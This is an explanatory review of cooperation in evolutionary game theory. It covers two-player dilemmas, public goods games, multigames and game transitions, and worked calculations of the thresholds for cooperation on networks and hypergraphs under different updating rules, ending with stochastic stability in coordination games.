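# Cooperation in public goods games, coordination games and populations that play several games

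## The games and the models of a population

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when each individual's success depends on what the others do. Its best-known problem is why cooperation is common among people, animals and even microbes, when cooperators bear a cost to benefit others and defectors take the benefit at no cost. Most models of this problem assume that the whole population plays a single game, usually the prisoner's dilemma. Many real situations have a different structure. A group may contribute to something that all its members can use, or a joint task may succeed only if both partners take part. People also face several such situations at once, and the situations change.

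A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Classical game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Such an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, point to games in which a central planner could easily improve on the equilibrium but individual incentives would undo the improvement. Classical theory also assumes that players reason perfectly. In evolutionary game theory, players instead inherit or copy their behaviour, and behaviours that earn more tend to spread. A model therefore needs a rule for how behaviours spread and a description of who meets whom, and its results can depend on both.

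### Four two-player games

When two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, there are four possible payoffs. Two cooperators get R each (the reward) and two defectors get P each (the punishment). If the choices differ, the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (the temptation). A player's better action depends on whether T is greater than R if the other cooperates, and on whether S is greater than P if the other defects. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four possible games.

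Adding the same number to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves both comparisons as they were. Theorists therefore usually fix R = 1 and P = 0, and every game becomes a point on a plane with T along the horizontal axis and S along the vertical. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, draw this plane for T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 cut it into quarters, one for each game. At the centres of the quarters lie these matrices, with C for a cooperating opponent and D for a defecting one:

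| Game | Order of payoffs | Payoff for cooperating (against C, against D) | Payoff for defecting (against C, against D) | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 1, −0.5 | 1.5, 0 | Both defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 | One cooperates and the other defects; or each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 | Both cooperate; both defect; or each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
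| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | Both cooperate |

The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The table uses b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have got 1 each by cooperating.

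In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c in total. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, neither gets home. Setting b = 1.5 and c = 1 gives the matrix in the table. With these values, each driver does best to shovel only if the other does not.

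The stag hunt comes from a remark of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other's action, so a player who expects cooperation should cooperate, and only doubt about the partner gives a reason to defect. In harmony, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so there is no conflict, and Perc and Szolnoki do not count it as a social dilemma. It still belongs on the plane because a population whose games change can end up playing it.

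In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) call T − R the gamble-intending dilemma, roughly the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S the risk-averting dilemma, the loss from being exploited. Players of the prisoner's dilemma face both, players of the snowdrift game face only the first, and players of the stag hunt face only the second. Simulation studies often use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which S = P = 0 and only T varies, staying above 1. This game is on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, because a player facing a defector gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting.

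### Public goods games

Many problems of cooperation involve groups, and the standard model for them is the linear public goods game. Each of G players either cooperates by contributing one unit to a common pool or defects by contributing nothing. A factor r multiplies the pool, and all G players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the payoffs in a group with n cooperators as rn/G for each defector and rn/G − 1 for each cooperator.

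Take G = 5 and r = 3. Every unit in the pool becomes three, and each member receives 0.6 of it.

| Contributors in the group | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A player whose four partners all contribute gets 2.0 by contributing and 2.4 by holding back. If none of the partners contributes, the player gets −0.4 by contributing and 0 by holding back. The difference is 0.4 however many partners contribute, because a contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 0.6 of it. For each unit contributed, the contributor gets back r/G, so contributing loses money whenever r is below G. The group gains r − 1 from each contribution, so it benefits whenever r exceeds 1. When r is between 1 and G, each player does better by not contributing, even though everyone would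 be better off if all contributed than if none did.

With G = 2 the payoffs are R = r − 1, S = r/2 − 1, T = r/2 and P = 0. T is greater than R and P is greater than S if r is below 2, and R is greater than P if r is above 1. The two-player public goods game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for r between 1 and 2, specifically a donation game with b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2.

Within a single group, the linear public goods game reduces to a sum of pairwise games, although Perc and colleagues use it to illustrate their claim that group interactions in general do not. For G = 5 and r = 3, a contributor bears a net cost of 0.4 and gives 0.6 to each of four partners, which is equivalent to four donation games with b = 0.6 and c = 0.1. The reduction fails when the return is not proportional to the number of contributors, for instance when the group produces nothing until a minimum number contribute.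 Perc and colleagues have a stronger case when groups overlap on a network. On a square lattice, a player usually belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. Players who are not neighbours then affect each other's payoffs through the groups they share.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but in a game with two, the players also need to know which one to expect. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for this, which can select different equilibria in a simple stag hunt. A player who hunts stag gets 1 if the other player does too, and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets a, which is between 0 and 1, whatever the other player does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

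An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the alternative. Joint stag hunting is always payoff-dominant because a is less than 1. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the partner will do and so considers stag and hare equally likely. If a hunter believes that the partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag yields p on average and hunting hare yields a, so stag is the better choice only if p exceeds a. Setting p to 1/2 shows that joint stag hunting is risk-dominant if a is below 1/2, and joint hare hunting is if a is above it. If a is 0.7, for example, both hunters would be better off hunting stag together, but each would have to be more than 70 per cent sure of the other before choosing stag.

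By the same reasoning, cooperation is risk-dominant in any stag hunt when R + S is greater than T + P. Which of the two equilibria a population reaches in the long run depends on how its members learn and how often they make mistakes.

### Well-mixed populations

The simplest model of a population is a very large one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, f their average payoff and g the average payoff of defectors. The replicator equation gives the rate at which x changes:

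dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g)

Cooperators become more common when they earn more than defectors and rarer when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) stops the change once one of the behaviours has disappeared. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so f = xR + (1 − x)S, and likewise g = xT + (1 − x)P. The difference is

f − g = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

These terms are the two comparisons from the T–S plane, weighted by how common each kind of opponent is. If the terms have opposite signs, they cancel at one mixture of the population, x = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P).

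In the prisoner's dilemma both terms are negative, so cooperators earn less than defectors at every value of x, and their share falls to zero unless everyone cooperates at the start. In the donation game the difference is −c, however many cooperators there are. The linear public goods game also has a constant difference, r/G − 1, which is −0.4 in the example with five players. In the harmony game both terms are positive, and cooperators take over.

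In the snowdrift game, cooperators do better than defectors when they are rare, because they mostly meet defectors and S is greater than P, but worse when they are common, because T is greater than R. The population therefore moves towards a stable mixture from either side. With the values in the table, half the population cooperates in this mixture, and the share would be higher if shovelling took less effort.

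In the stag hunt, by contrast, both uniform populations are stable and the mixture at x = a is unstable, which theorists call bistability. With the simple payoffs, stag hunters earn x on average and hare hunters earn a, so stag hunting grows if x starts above a and dies out if x starts below it. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore also the one that the population reaches from more than half of the possible starting points.

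Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, show that the replicator equation describes a very large population in which players occasionally compare payoffs with a randomly chosen member and adopt that member's behaviour at a rate that increases linearly with the payoff difference. The change can represent either learning or reproduction. The derivation also assumes that the two players who compare payoffs have not just played each other, which is true on almost no network.

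### Networks and updating rules

In a structured population, each player occupies a node of a network and plays only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. The number of neighbours is the player's degree, k. On a square lattice, every player usually has degree 4. Other networks have very unequal degrees, particularly scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours and most players have few. If every player is linked to every other, the population is well mixed.

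The model also needs an updating rule, and two of them account for most of the literature. Under death-birth updating, which Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, use for their main results, a step runs as follows:

1. All players play with their neighbours and add up their payoffs.
2. A player chosen at random dies and leaves an empty site.
3. The neighbours of the site compete to fill it with a copy of themselves, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.

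*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes the rule as social learning, which doesn't require anyone to die. A randomly chosen person reconsiders their behaviour and adopts a neighbour's, favouring fitter neighbours.

Fitness in this model is 1 − δ + δπ, where π is the player's total payoff and δ measures how strongly payoff affects fitness. For example, the empty site might have one cooperator neighbour with payoff 4 and three defector neighbours with payoff 1. If δ = 1, fitness equals payoff and the cooperator fills the site with probability 4/7, or 57 per cent. If δ = 0.01, the fitnesses are 1.03 and 1.00, and the probability is 25.6 per cent, slightly more than the 25 per cent it would be if all four neighbours were equally likely to fill the site.

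Under pairwise comparison a randomly chosen player looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour's behaviour with a probability given by the Fermi function:

1 / (1 + exp(−(neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/K))

The constant K represents noise, meaning errors and poor information, and its inverse 1/K is the strength of selection. *Coevolutionary success-driven multigames* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) uses K = 0.1, a common choice in simulations. A player then copies a neighbour who earns 0.5 more with probability 0.993, and one who earns 0.5 less with probability 0.007. With K = 100, both probabilities are within about a tenth of a percentage point of one half. Perc and Szolnoki caution that in networks with unequal degrees, players with many neighbours collect larger payoffs, so the same K does not represent the same noise for everyone.

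Calculations mostly assume weak selection, in which payoffs change a player's chance of being copied only slightly. One defence of this assumption is that a single game is usually one of many things that affect success. It also makes the mathematics easier. Without selection, a lone cooperator placed at random in a population of N players has a chance of exactly 1/N of eventually taking over, and theorists can then work out whether a small effect of payoffs raises or lowers that chance. But results for weak selection do not automatically carry over to strong selection. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows a game with T = 1.7 on a lattice of 100 by 100 players under two strengths of selection. At 0.01, the pattern looks like random drift and one behaviour soon takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist together in shifting patches.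 A simulation with K = 0.1 has a selection strength of 10, far stronger than either.

Networks are of interest mainly because of network reciprocity, in which cooperators survive by forming clusters and so mostly meeting one another. Perc and Szolnoki trace the idea to Martin Nowak and Robert May, who found in 1992 that cooperators on a square lattice could protect themselves in this way. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, a cooperator alone among defectors earns −2 from its four neighbours, while one inside a cluster earns 4. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one and earns 2.5, while the defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.5. Copying across this border therefore favours cooperation. The protection is incomplete, because a lone defector inside the cluster earns 6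 and its neighbours will tend to copy it. As they do, however, the defectors have fewer cooperating neighbours to exploit.

Clustering does not guarantee more cooperation than in a well-mixed population. Neighbours on a network both play and compete with each other, and Hauert and Miękisz calculated the effect of this without any clusters. If competitors always play each other and meet their other partners at random, the share of stag hunters needed for success rises from a to ka/(k − 1), or from 1/2 to 2/3 when a = 1/2 and k = 4. In the snowdrift game from the table, the stable share of cooperators falls from 1/2 to 1/6. This explains the odd-looking result that a lattice can have fewer cooperators in the snowdrift game than the replicator equation gives. The lattice does increase cooperation compared with a well-mixed population in which competitors also play each other. The updating rule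 also matters. In Su and colleagues' results for the donation game under weak selection, cooperators can gain the advantage with death-birth updating if b/c is high enough, but never with pairwise comparison.

### Populations with more than one game

So far every player has faced the same payoffs throughout. The four main ways to relax this assumption are to attach the game to a player, to a separate activity, to a moment in time, or to a behaviour that others can copy.

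In a multigame, different players use different payoff matrices. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Different perceptions of social dilemmas*, give the example of two drivers who meet in a narrow street, one in a cheap old car and the other in an expensive new one. Both have the same choice, but the owner of the new car has more to lose from a collision. In the paper's model, some players have a positive S and others a negative one, so the same meeting can be a snowdrift game for one player and a prisoner's dilemma for the other.

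Parallel games are several games that a player takes part in at once, possibly with a different action in each. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of colleagues who work together on several projects. Someone may do their share of the work on one project and little on another, and a colleague who notices may respond on either. With two games and two actions in each, there are four types of player, and a player's success depends on the sum of their payoffs across the games.

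In a game transition, the game changes because of the players' actions or for outside reasons. Su and colleagues use the example of a common pasture. Herders who keep too many animals degrade the land and have less to share in later seasons, while restraint preserves it. Their actions now determine which game they play next. Pi and colleagues study changes that the players do not cause, such as those in the corn market, where buyers have the advantage after the harvest and sellers have it in winter. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) calls such transitions exogenous.

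Game copying means that a player adopts another player's payoff matrix, with or without that player's strategy. A farmer who sees a neighbour prosper might plant the same crop and also adopt the neighbour's habit of sharing irrigation water. The habit is a strategy, while the crop changes the game because it changes the benefit of sharing water. In the model from *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2023), a player considers copying the game and the strategy with separate probabilities, and a Fermi function then determines each adoption. If the probability for games is zero, only strategies spread, as in the usual model.

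The terminology varies between papers. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc use "multigame" for a game in which different players have different payoff matrices. In *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games* (2013), the word refers to parallel games, in which a population plays two games simultaneously and adds up the payoffs. Venkateswaran and Gokhale (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games*, likewise use "multi-game dynamics" for parallel games, while Donahue and colleagues call their parallel games multichannel games. *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations* (2016) treats "multigames" and "mixed games" as synonyms and lets the matrices differ over time as well as between players.

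"Coevolution" is used even more loosely. Perc and Szolnoki apply it to models in which some other property evolves along with the strategies, such as the links between players, their mobility or their age, and they noted in 2009 that others had used the word for rather different processes. In Szolnoki and Perc's "coevolutionary multigames", a player's temptation to defect drops after a profitable round, on the reasoning that a rich passenger is less tempted than a poor one to ride without a ticket. Players in these populations do not copy each other's matrices, but matrices do pass between players in the model of Sadekar and colleagues, who also write of games and strategies that co-evolve.

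## Calculated thresholds for cooperation on networks

How much a network helps cooperators depends on the game. This section compares the donation game, the stag hunt and the linear public goods game by applying the same calculation to each. It assumes that the network is large, every player has k neighbours, selection is weak, and strategies spread by death-birth updating. The numerical examples use k = 4, as on a square lattice.

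The calculation starts with one cooperator at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If strategies change only by copying, the population ends with either all cooperators or all defectors. The chance that it ends with all cooperators is the cooperator's fixation probability, which is 1/N when payoffs have no effect. Two tests of whether selection favours cooperation are common. The first is whether this probability exceeds 1/N, and the second is whether it exceeds the fixation probability of a lone defector among N − 1 cooperators. The tests agree for the donation game and the linear public goods game but not for the stag hunt, for which this report puts the second test first.

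### How alike nearby players are

Copying makes neighbours alike even when payoffs don't influence it. Wang, Li and Szolnoki calculate this effect for a large network without triangles (three players who are all neighbours of each other). If 10 per cent of the population cooperates and each player has k = 4 neighbours, about 40 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 7 per cent of a defector's.

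A random walk can be used to calculate how this likeness fades with distance. The walk starts at a cooperator and moves at random from neighbour to neighbour. Every player got its strategy from a neighbour, so on average a player is as likely to match the starting cooperator as its neighbours are. One more step therefore doesn't change the chance of finding a cooperator, unless the walk is back at its start. From there, the next step leads to a neighbour, and the chance falls from 1 to a lower value, 1 − d. Each step therefore lowers the chance of finding a cooperator by d times the chance that the walk was back at its start just before that step. If every player has four neighbours, the chance of being back at the start is 1/4 after two steps and, without triangles, zero after one or three.

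| Steps from the cooperator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a cooperator | 1 | 1 − d | 1 − d | 1 − 1.25d | 1 − 1.25d |

Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it, so competitors are two steps apart. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than the player at the end of a two-step walk from it. The value of d cancels out of this comparison.

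### The donation game and the stag hunt

In the donation game, a cooperator pays c per neighbour and gets b from each neighbour who cooperates, so its average payoff is b(1 − d) − c. Its rival two steps away is a cooperator with probability 1 − d. The rival's neighbours are three steps from the first cooperator, so the rival's average payoff is b(1 − 1.25d) − c(1 − d). The cooperator is ahead by 0.25bd − cd, which is positive if b/c > 4. With k neighbours instead of four, 1/k replaces 0.25 and the condition becomes b/c > k.

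Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, first derived this rule with pair approximation, a method that tracks neighbouring pairs and ignores larger patterns. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) then proved that for any b/c above k, selection favours cooperation on every sufficiently large network in which all players have k neighbours. Smaller populations need a somewhat higher ratio. With 100 players and k = 4, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.26.

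The stag hunt needs an extra step, because its payoffs do not separate into a cost that depends on one player and a benefit that depends on the other. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, use a general result for two-player games. By the second test, selection favours cooperation if

σR + S > T + σP

The number σ depends on the network and the updating rule but not on the payoffs, so the donation game is enough to find it. If the donation game's threshold is k, the number of neighbours, then σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 5/3 for four neighbours. σ would also be 5/3 if players met others with their own strategy in five of every eight encounters.

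In the simple stag hunt, R = 1, S = 0, and hunting hare always yields a. The condition becomes a < (k + 1)/(2k), which is a < 0.625 for k = 4. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition is a < 0.5, which is also the condition for stag hunting to be risk-dominant. If a = 0.6, hare hunting is risk-dominant, but selection favours stag hunting on the network with k = 4.

### The public goods game

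When public goods groups overlap on a network, a cooperator with four neighbours contributes one unit to each of five groups of five, the one centred on itself and the four centred on its neighbours. Each unit is multiplied by r and divided equally among the group's five members, which makes 25 shares of r/5 in total. The contributor gets five of these shares back. Each neighbour belongs to two of the five groups, so the four neighbours receive eight shares. The other 12 go to players who are not the contributor's neighbours. On a square lattice, each of the four diagonal players gets two of these, and each of the four players two places away in a straight line gets one.

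Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, write a player's payoff in terms of random walks, which makes it possible to use the table above. Averaged over the five groups, a cooperator earns

(r/25)(1 + 8s₁ + 16s₂) − 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the chances of finding a cooperator after one and two steps. The 16 two-step walks include four that return to the contributor, which is why the first number in the bracket is 1 and not 5. For the rival two steps away, every distance increases by two. The difference between their payoffs is d(7r/25 − 1), so selection favours cooperation if r is greater than 25/7, or about 3.57. The general formula without triangles is r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3). In a large well-mixed population with random groups of five, r would have to exceed 5.

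The 12 shares that go to strangers make cooperation harder. If the neighbours received them instead, the game would be a donation game in which a contributor has a net cost of 1 − r/5 and gives away 4r/5. The b/c rule would then require only r > 2.5. Under death-birth updating, the contributor competes with these strangers, who are two steps away, so a benefit to them partly cancels the contributor's advantage.

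Triangles reduce this loss, because some players reached in two steps are also direct neighbours. On a square lattice where players also count diagonal neighbours, k = 8 and groups have nine members. Wang and Szolnoki's threshold for this lattice is 81/14, or 5.79, while the formula without triangles would give 7.36. Pair approximation does not capture this difference. *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions* (2014) applied it to these overlapping groups and found that it agreed well with simulations of 400 players, but less well on random networks with an average of ten neighbours. Peña, Wu and colleagues likewise found in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (2016) that their approximation matched simulations on random regular networks but differed systematically on some others.

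### Why the updating rule matters

Under pairwise comparison, the network does not help cooperators. A cooperator competes with its immediate neighbours, who are as likely to have cooperating neighbours as it is, because the chance of reaching a cooperator is the same after one step as after two. In the donation game, the cooperator's disadvantage is therefore cd, however large b is. In the stag hunt, σ returns to 1 and the threshold to 0.5. In the public goods game, the payoff difference becomes d(r/5 − 1), so r has to exceed 5. There is then no dilemma, because players get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

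The same is true of birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its copy replaces a random neighbour. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives σ = (N − 2)/N for this rule, the same as in a well-mixed population. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the donation game, even if the cooperators start in a cluster.

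Imitation updating lies between the extremes. A player chooses a strategy in proportion to fitness, as under death-birth updating, but also counts itself among the candidates. With four neighbours, a cooperator then competes with a mixture of players, one third of them one step away and two thirds two steps away. The thresholds for a large network without triangles are:

| Updating rule, k = 4 | Donation game: b/c above | Stag hunt: a below | Public goods game: r above |
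|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 4 | 0.625 | 3.57 |
| Imitation | 6 | 0.583 | 3.95 |
| Pairwise comparison | Never | 0.5 | 5 |
| Well-mixed population | Never | 0.5 | 5 |

Wang and Szolnoki connect the rules through inertia, the extra weight a player gives its own strategy. The public goods threshold is the death-birth value of 3.57 if a player's own strategy has no weight, the imitation value if it has equal weight, and approaches 5 as inertia increases. They checked the calculation for imitation in simulations on a 20-by-20 lattice, starting with half the players cooperating. For each level of inertia they tried, the average share of cooperators over 10,000 runs rose above one half at about the predicted r.

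We cannot learn from the mathematics which rule people or animals follow. This matters most for the donation game, where the threshold is 4 under one rule and does not exist under another.

### Networks of any shape

Few real networks give everyone the same number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues solved the donation game and other two-player games for any network, including networks with links of different strength. They trace strategies back in time. Two players must have the same strategy if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and following each player's ancestry backwards is a random walk on the network. If tₙ is the average time until two such walks meet, starting from players n steps apart, the death-birth threshold is

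(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

A computer can find these times by solving a set of linear equations. On a star, where one hub is linked to many leaves, three steps from a leaf always lead to the hub, as one step does, so t₃ = t₁ and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2.

Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each player has four neighbours, one of them a close partner with whom it interacts w times as often as with each of the others. The threshold in a large population is (w + 3)²/(w² + 3), which is 4 when all ties are equal, 3 when w = 3 and 1.64 when w = 10. Players in this model also copy each other along the same ties, so close partners tend to share a strategy and receive most of each other's benefits.

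Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation was possible on 71 per cent of them, and the threshold on these was always above the average number of neighbours. Networks with the same average could have very different thresholds, and even a full list of how many neighbours each player has does not determine the result.

*Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) extends the method to public goods games in which each player forms a group with its neighbours. Wang and Su examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players and found a threshold for cooperation on every one except the fully connected networks. In the donation game, more than half of the networks allowed no cooperation under death-birth updating, and no network allowed it under pairwise comparison. They conclude that public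 goods games have a fundamental advantage in supporting cooperation.

This comparison makes the advantage look larger than it is, because a contributor to a public good gets part of the contribution back, whereas a donor gets nothing. No group in these small networks has more than eight members, so contributing is profitable for everyone when r is above 8. Yet Wang and Su describe the conditions as relaxed in about 99 per cent of the networks, a category that includes thresholds up to 30.

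Their best-known example, the large star, has the same problem. Under all the updating rules they studied, selection favours cooperation in the public goods game only when r exceeds 4, at which point everyone would gain from contributing anyway. A leaf contributes two units, one to the pair it forms with the hub and one to the hub's large group. It gets back r/2 from the pair and almost nothing from the large group, so it breaks even at about r = 4. The hub, which takes part in many pairs, breaks even at about r = 2.

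Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the death-birth threshold to 20/11, or about 1.82. Every group has at least two members, so contributing is a loss for everyone when r is below 2, yet selection favours it when r is between 1.82 and 2. Under pairwise comparison the threshold is 8/3, or about 2.67, at which hubs gain from contributing but leaves still lose. The rule that pairwise comparison does not help cooperation therefore holds for networks with equal degrees, but not for every public goods game on an unequal network.

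The four real networks that Wang and Su analysed look less favourable to cooperation. One describes alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, which have 7.25 allies on average. Cooperation has a threshold on this network under every updating rule, ranging from about 13 to 17 depending on the rule and on whether payoffs are added up or averaged. These values are high, given that in a group of average size, players would get back more than they put in from their own contribution alone once r exceeded 8.25.

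### Networks of groups

In the games above, links between pairs of players determine the groups. A hypergraph describes the groups directly. Each of its links is a group, such as a family or a project team, and a player can belong to several. A player can copy any member of its groups, which includes everyone who shares in its contributions.

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) extends pair approximation to whole groups for these networks. Every player belongs to k groups of ℓ members. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c in each group and gives b to every other member. The condition for cooperation under death-birth updating is again b/c > k, whatever the size of the groups. A cooperator's contribution must still produce more total benefit in larger groups, because more people each receive b.

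The threshold for the linear public goods game follows from this rule. A contributor bears a net cost of 1 − r/ℓ and gives r/ℓ to each of the others, so r must exceed ℓk/(k + 1). For players who each belong to two groups of three, the threshold is 2, compared with 3 in a well-mixed population. For four groups of five, it is 4, compared with 5. As players join more groups, the threshold approaches the group size, which is its value in a well-mixed population.

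These formulas assume that groups overlap little. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions for hypergraphs with groups of any size and any overlap, under five updating rules. For example, suppose that each player belongs to six groups of three. If any two players share at most one group, the paper's death-birth formula gives a threshold of 18/7, or about 2.57, the same as the hyperedge approximation. If players who meet always share exactly two groups, as when the groups are the triangles of a triangular lattice, the threshold falls to 2.25. The overlap concentrates a cooperator's benefits on fewer people, much as a strong tie does in a pairwise network.

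The updating rule also affects the threshold on hypergraphs. Wang, Yi and colleagues found that their version of pairwise comparison requires r to exceed the average group size. Thresholds were lowest when players chose a group with high fitness and then copied a random member. This rule favours cooperators because a cooperator raises the fitness of its whole group, and defectors in that group are no more likely to be copied than it is. When the researchers replaced four real hypergraphs, such as networks of co-authors, with ordinary networks of pairs, the thresholds rose. Part of that increase must come from larger groups, because a player on the ordinary network forms a single group with everyone from all its original groups.

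The calculations for hypergraphs involve more approximation than those for pairs. Wang, Yi and colleagues ignore some correlations between neighbours, although their predictions agreed with simulations. Exact methods exist, but Sheng and colleagues note that they become impractical for groups of four or more. The hyperedge approximation can handle groups of this size, public goods with nonlinear returns, and a tendency to conform. If players are disproportionately likely to copy the more common strategy in a group, cooperation spreads less easily when it is rare, which raises the threshold.

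Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, model players who can visit neighbouring communities but almost always stay at home. Under this assumption, the number and size of the communities determine whether cooperation evolves, and the links between communities have no effect.

### What a threshold measures

A threshold shows whether selection favours cooperation, but the effect of selection can be tiny. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator has a 1 per cent chance of taking over (its fixation probability) if payoffs have no effect. Selection favours cooperation if that chance rises to 1.1 per cent, although the cooperator's line would still die out in almost 99 cases out of 100. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions that the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is not enough on its own to compare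 two networks, because it marks the point at which the fixation probability passes 1/N, where N is the population size, but does not measure how far the probability rises beyond that point.

In the stag hunt, the choice of test also matters. According to the formula that Sheng and colleagues give for two-player games, the first test favours stag hunting when a is below (k + 1)²/(3k²). For k = 4 this is 0.52, compared with 0.33 in a large well-mixed population. If a hare is worth 0.6, a lone stag hunter on the network is therefore less likely to take over than it would be by pure chance. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters is even less likely to take over, so the second test still favours stag hunting, as it does for any a below 0.625. If new strategies appear only rarely, the population will spend more of its time hunting stag, but it may take very long to switch between stag and hare.

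The formulas are exact only in the limit of weak selection. Allen and colleagues found them accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5 per cent. Stronger selection can produce outcomes that a fixation probability does not describe. In the lattice example from the previous section, where T = 1.7, R = 1 and the other payoffs are zero, weak selection favours cooperation only if σ exceeds 1.7. σ is 1.67 with four neighbours, so weak selection narrowly favours defection, yet cooperators persisted when selection was stronger.

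## Calculations for games with two stable outcomes

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, cooperators need no protection once they are common, but a population can get stuck hunting hare even though everyone would prefer that all hunt stag. The questions are then how a population moves from one outcome to the other and which outcome lasts longer.

Under the replicator equation, the starting point determines which of the two stable outcomes a population reaches. If a stag is worth 1 to each hunter and a hare is worth a = 0.75, stag hunting takes over only if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag at the start. A population that follows the equation never crosses this threshold later, but mistakes can carry a finite population across it.

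### Rare mistakes in a well-mixed population

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which everyone plays everyone else. Players move towards the action that earned more on average, but occasionally someone does the opposite by mistake. Enough simultaneous mistakes will move the population from one outcome to the other, so in the long run it visits both. An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, credits this concept to Dean Foster and Peyton Young.

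Finding the stochastically stable outcome mostly means counting the mistakes needed to move the population from one stable outcome to the other. Take ten players and a = 0.75. If n of them hunt stag, each stag hunter has n − 1 stag hunters among nine partners and earns (n − 1)/9 on average. This is more than the 0.75 a hare hunter earns only if n is at least 8. A population of hare hunters therefore needs eight simultaneous mistakes before stag hunters earn more than hare hunters, while a population of stag hunters needs only three before they earn less.

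Suppose that all ten players adjust in every round and each makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. Three or more players err in the same round about once in 8,800 rounds, and eight or more about once in 230 trillion. The population will therefore spend almost all its time hunting hare, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. In general, the risk-dominant outcome is harder to leave because leaving it takes mistakes by more than half of the players. Mailath and colleagues' model therefore selects hare hunting whenever a is above 1/2, apart from small corrections in small populations, even though stag hunting gives everyone a higher payoff.

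This prediction can take extremely long to come true. With 100 players instead of ten, leaving the stag-hunting outcome takes 25 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10²⁷ rounds. A population of that size that starts out hunting stag will therefore keep doing so for any practical length of time. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone.

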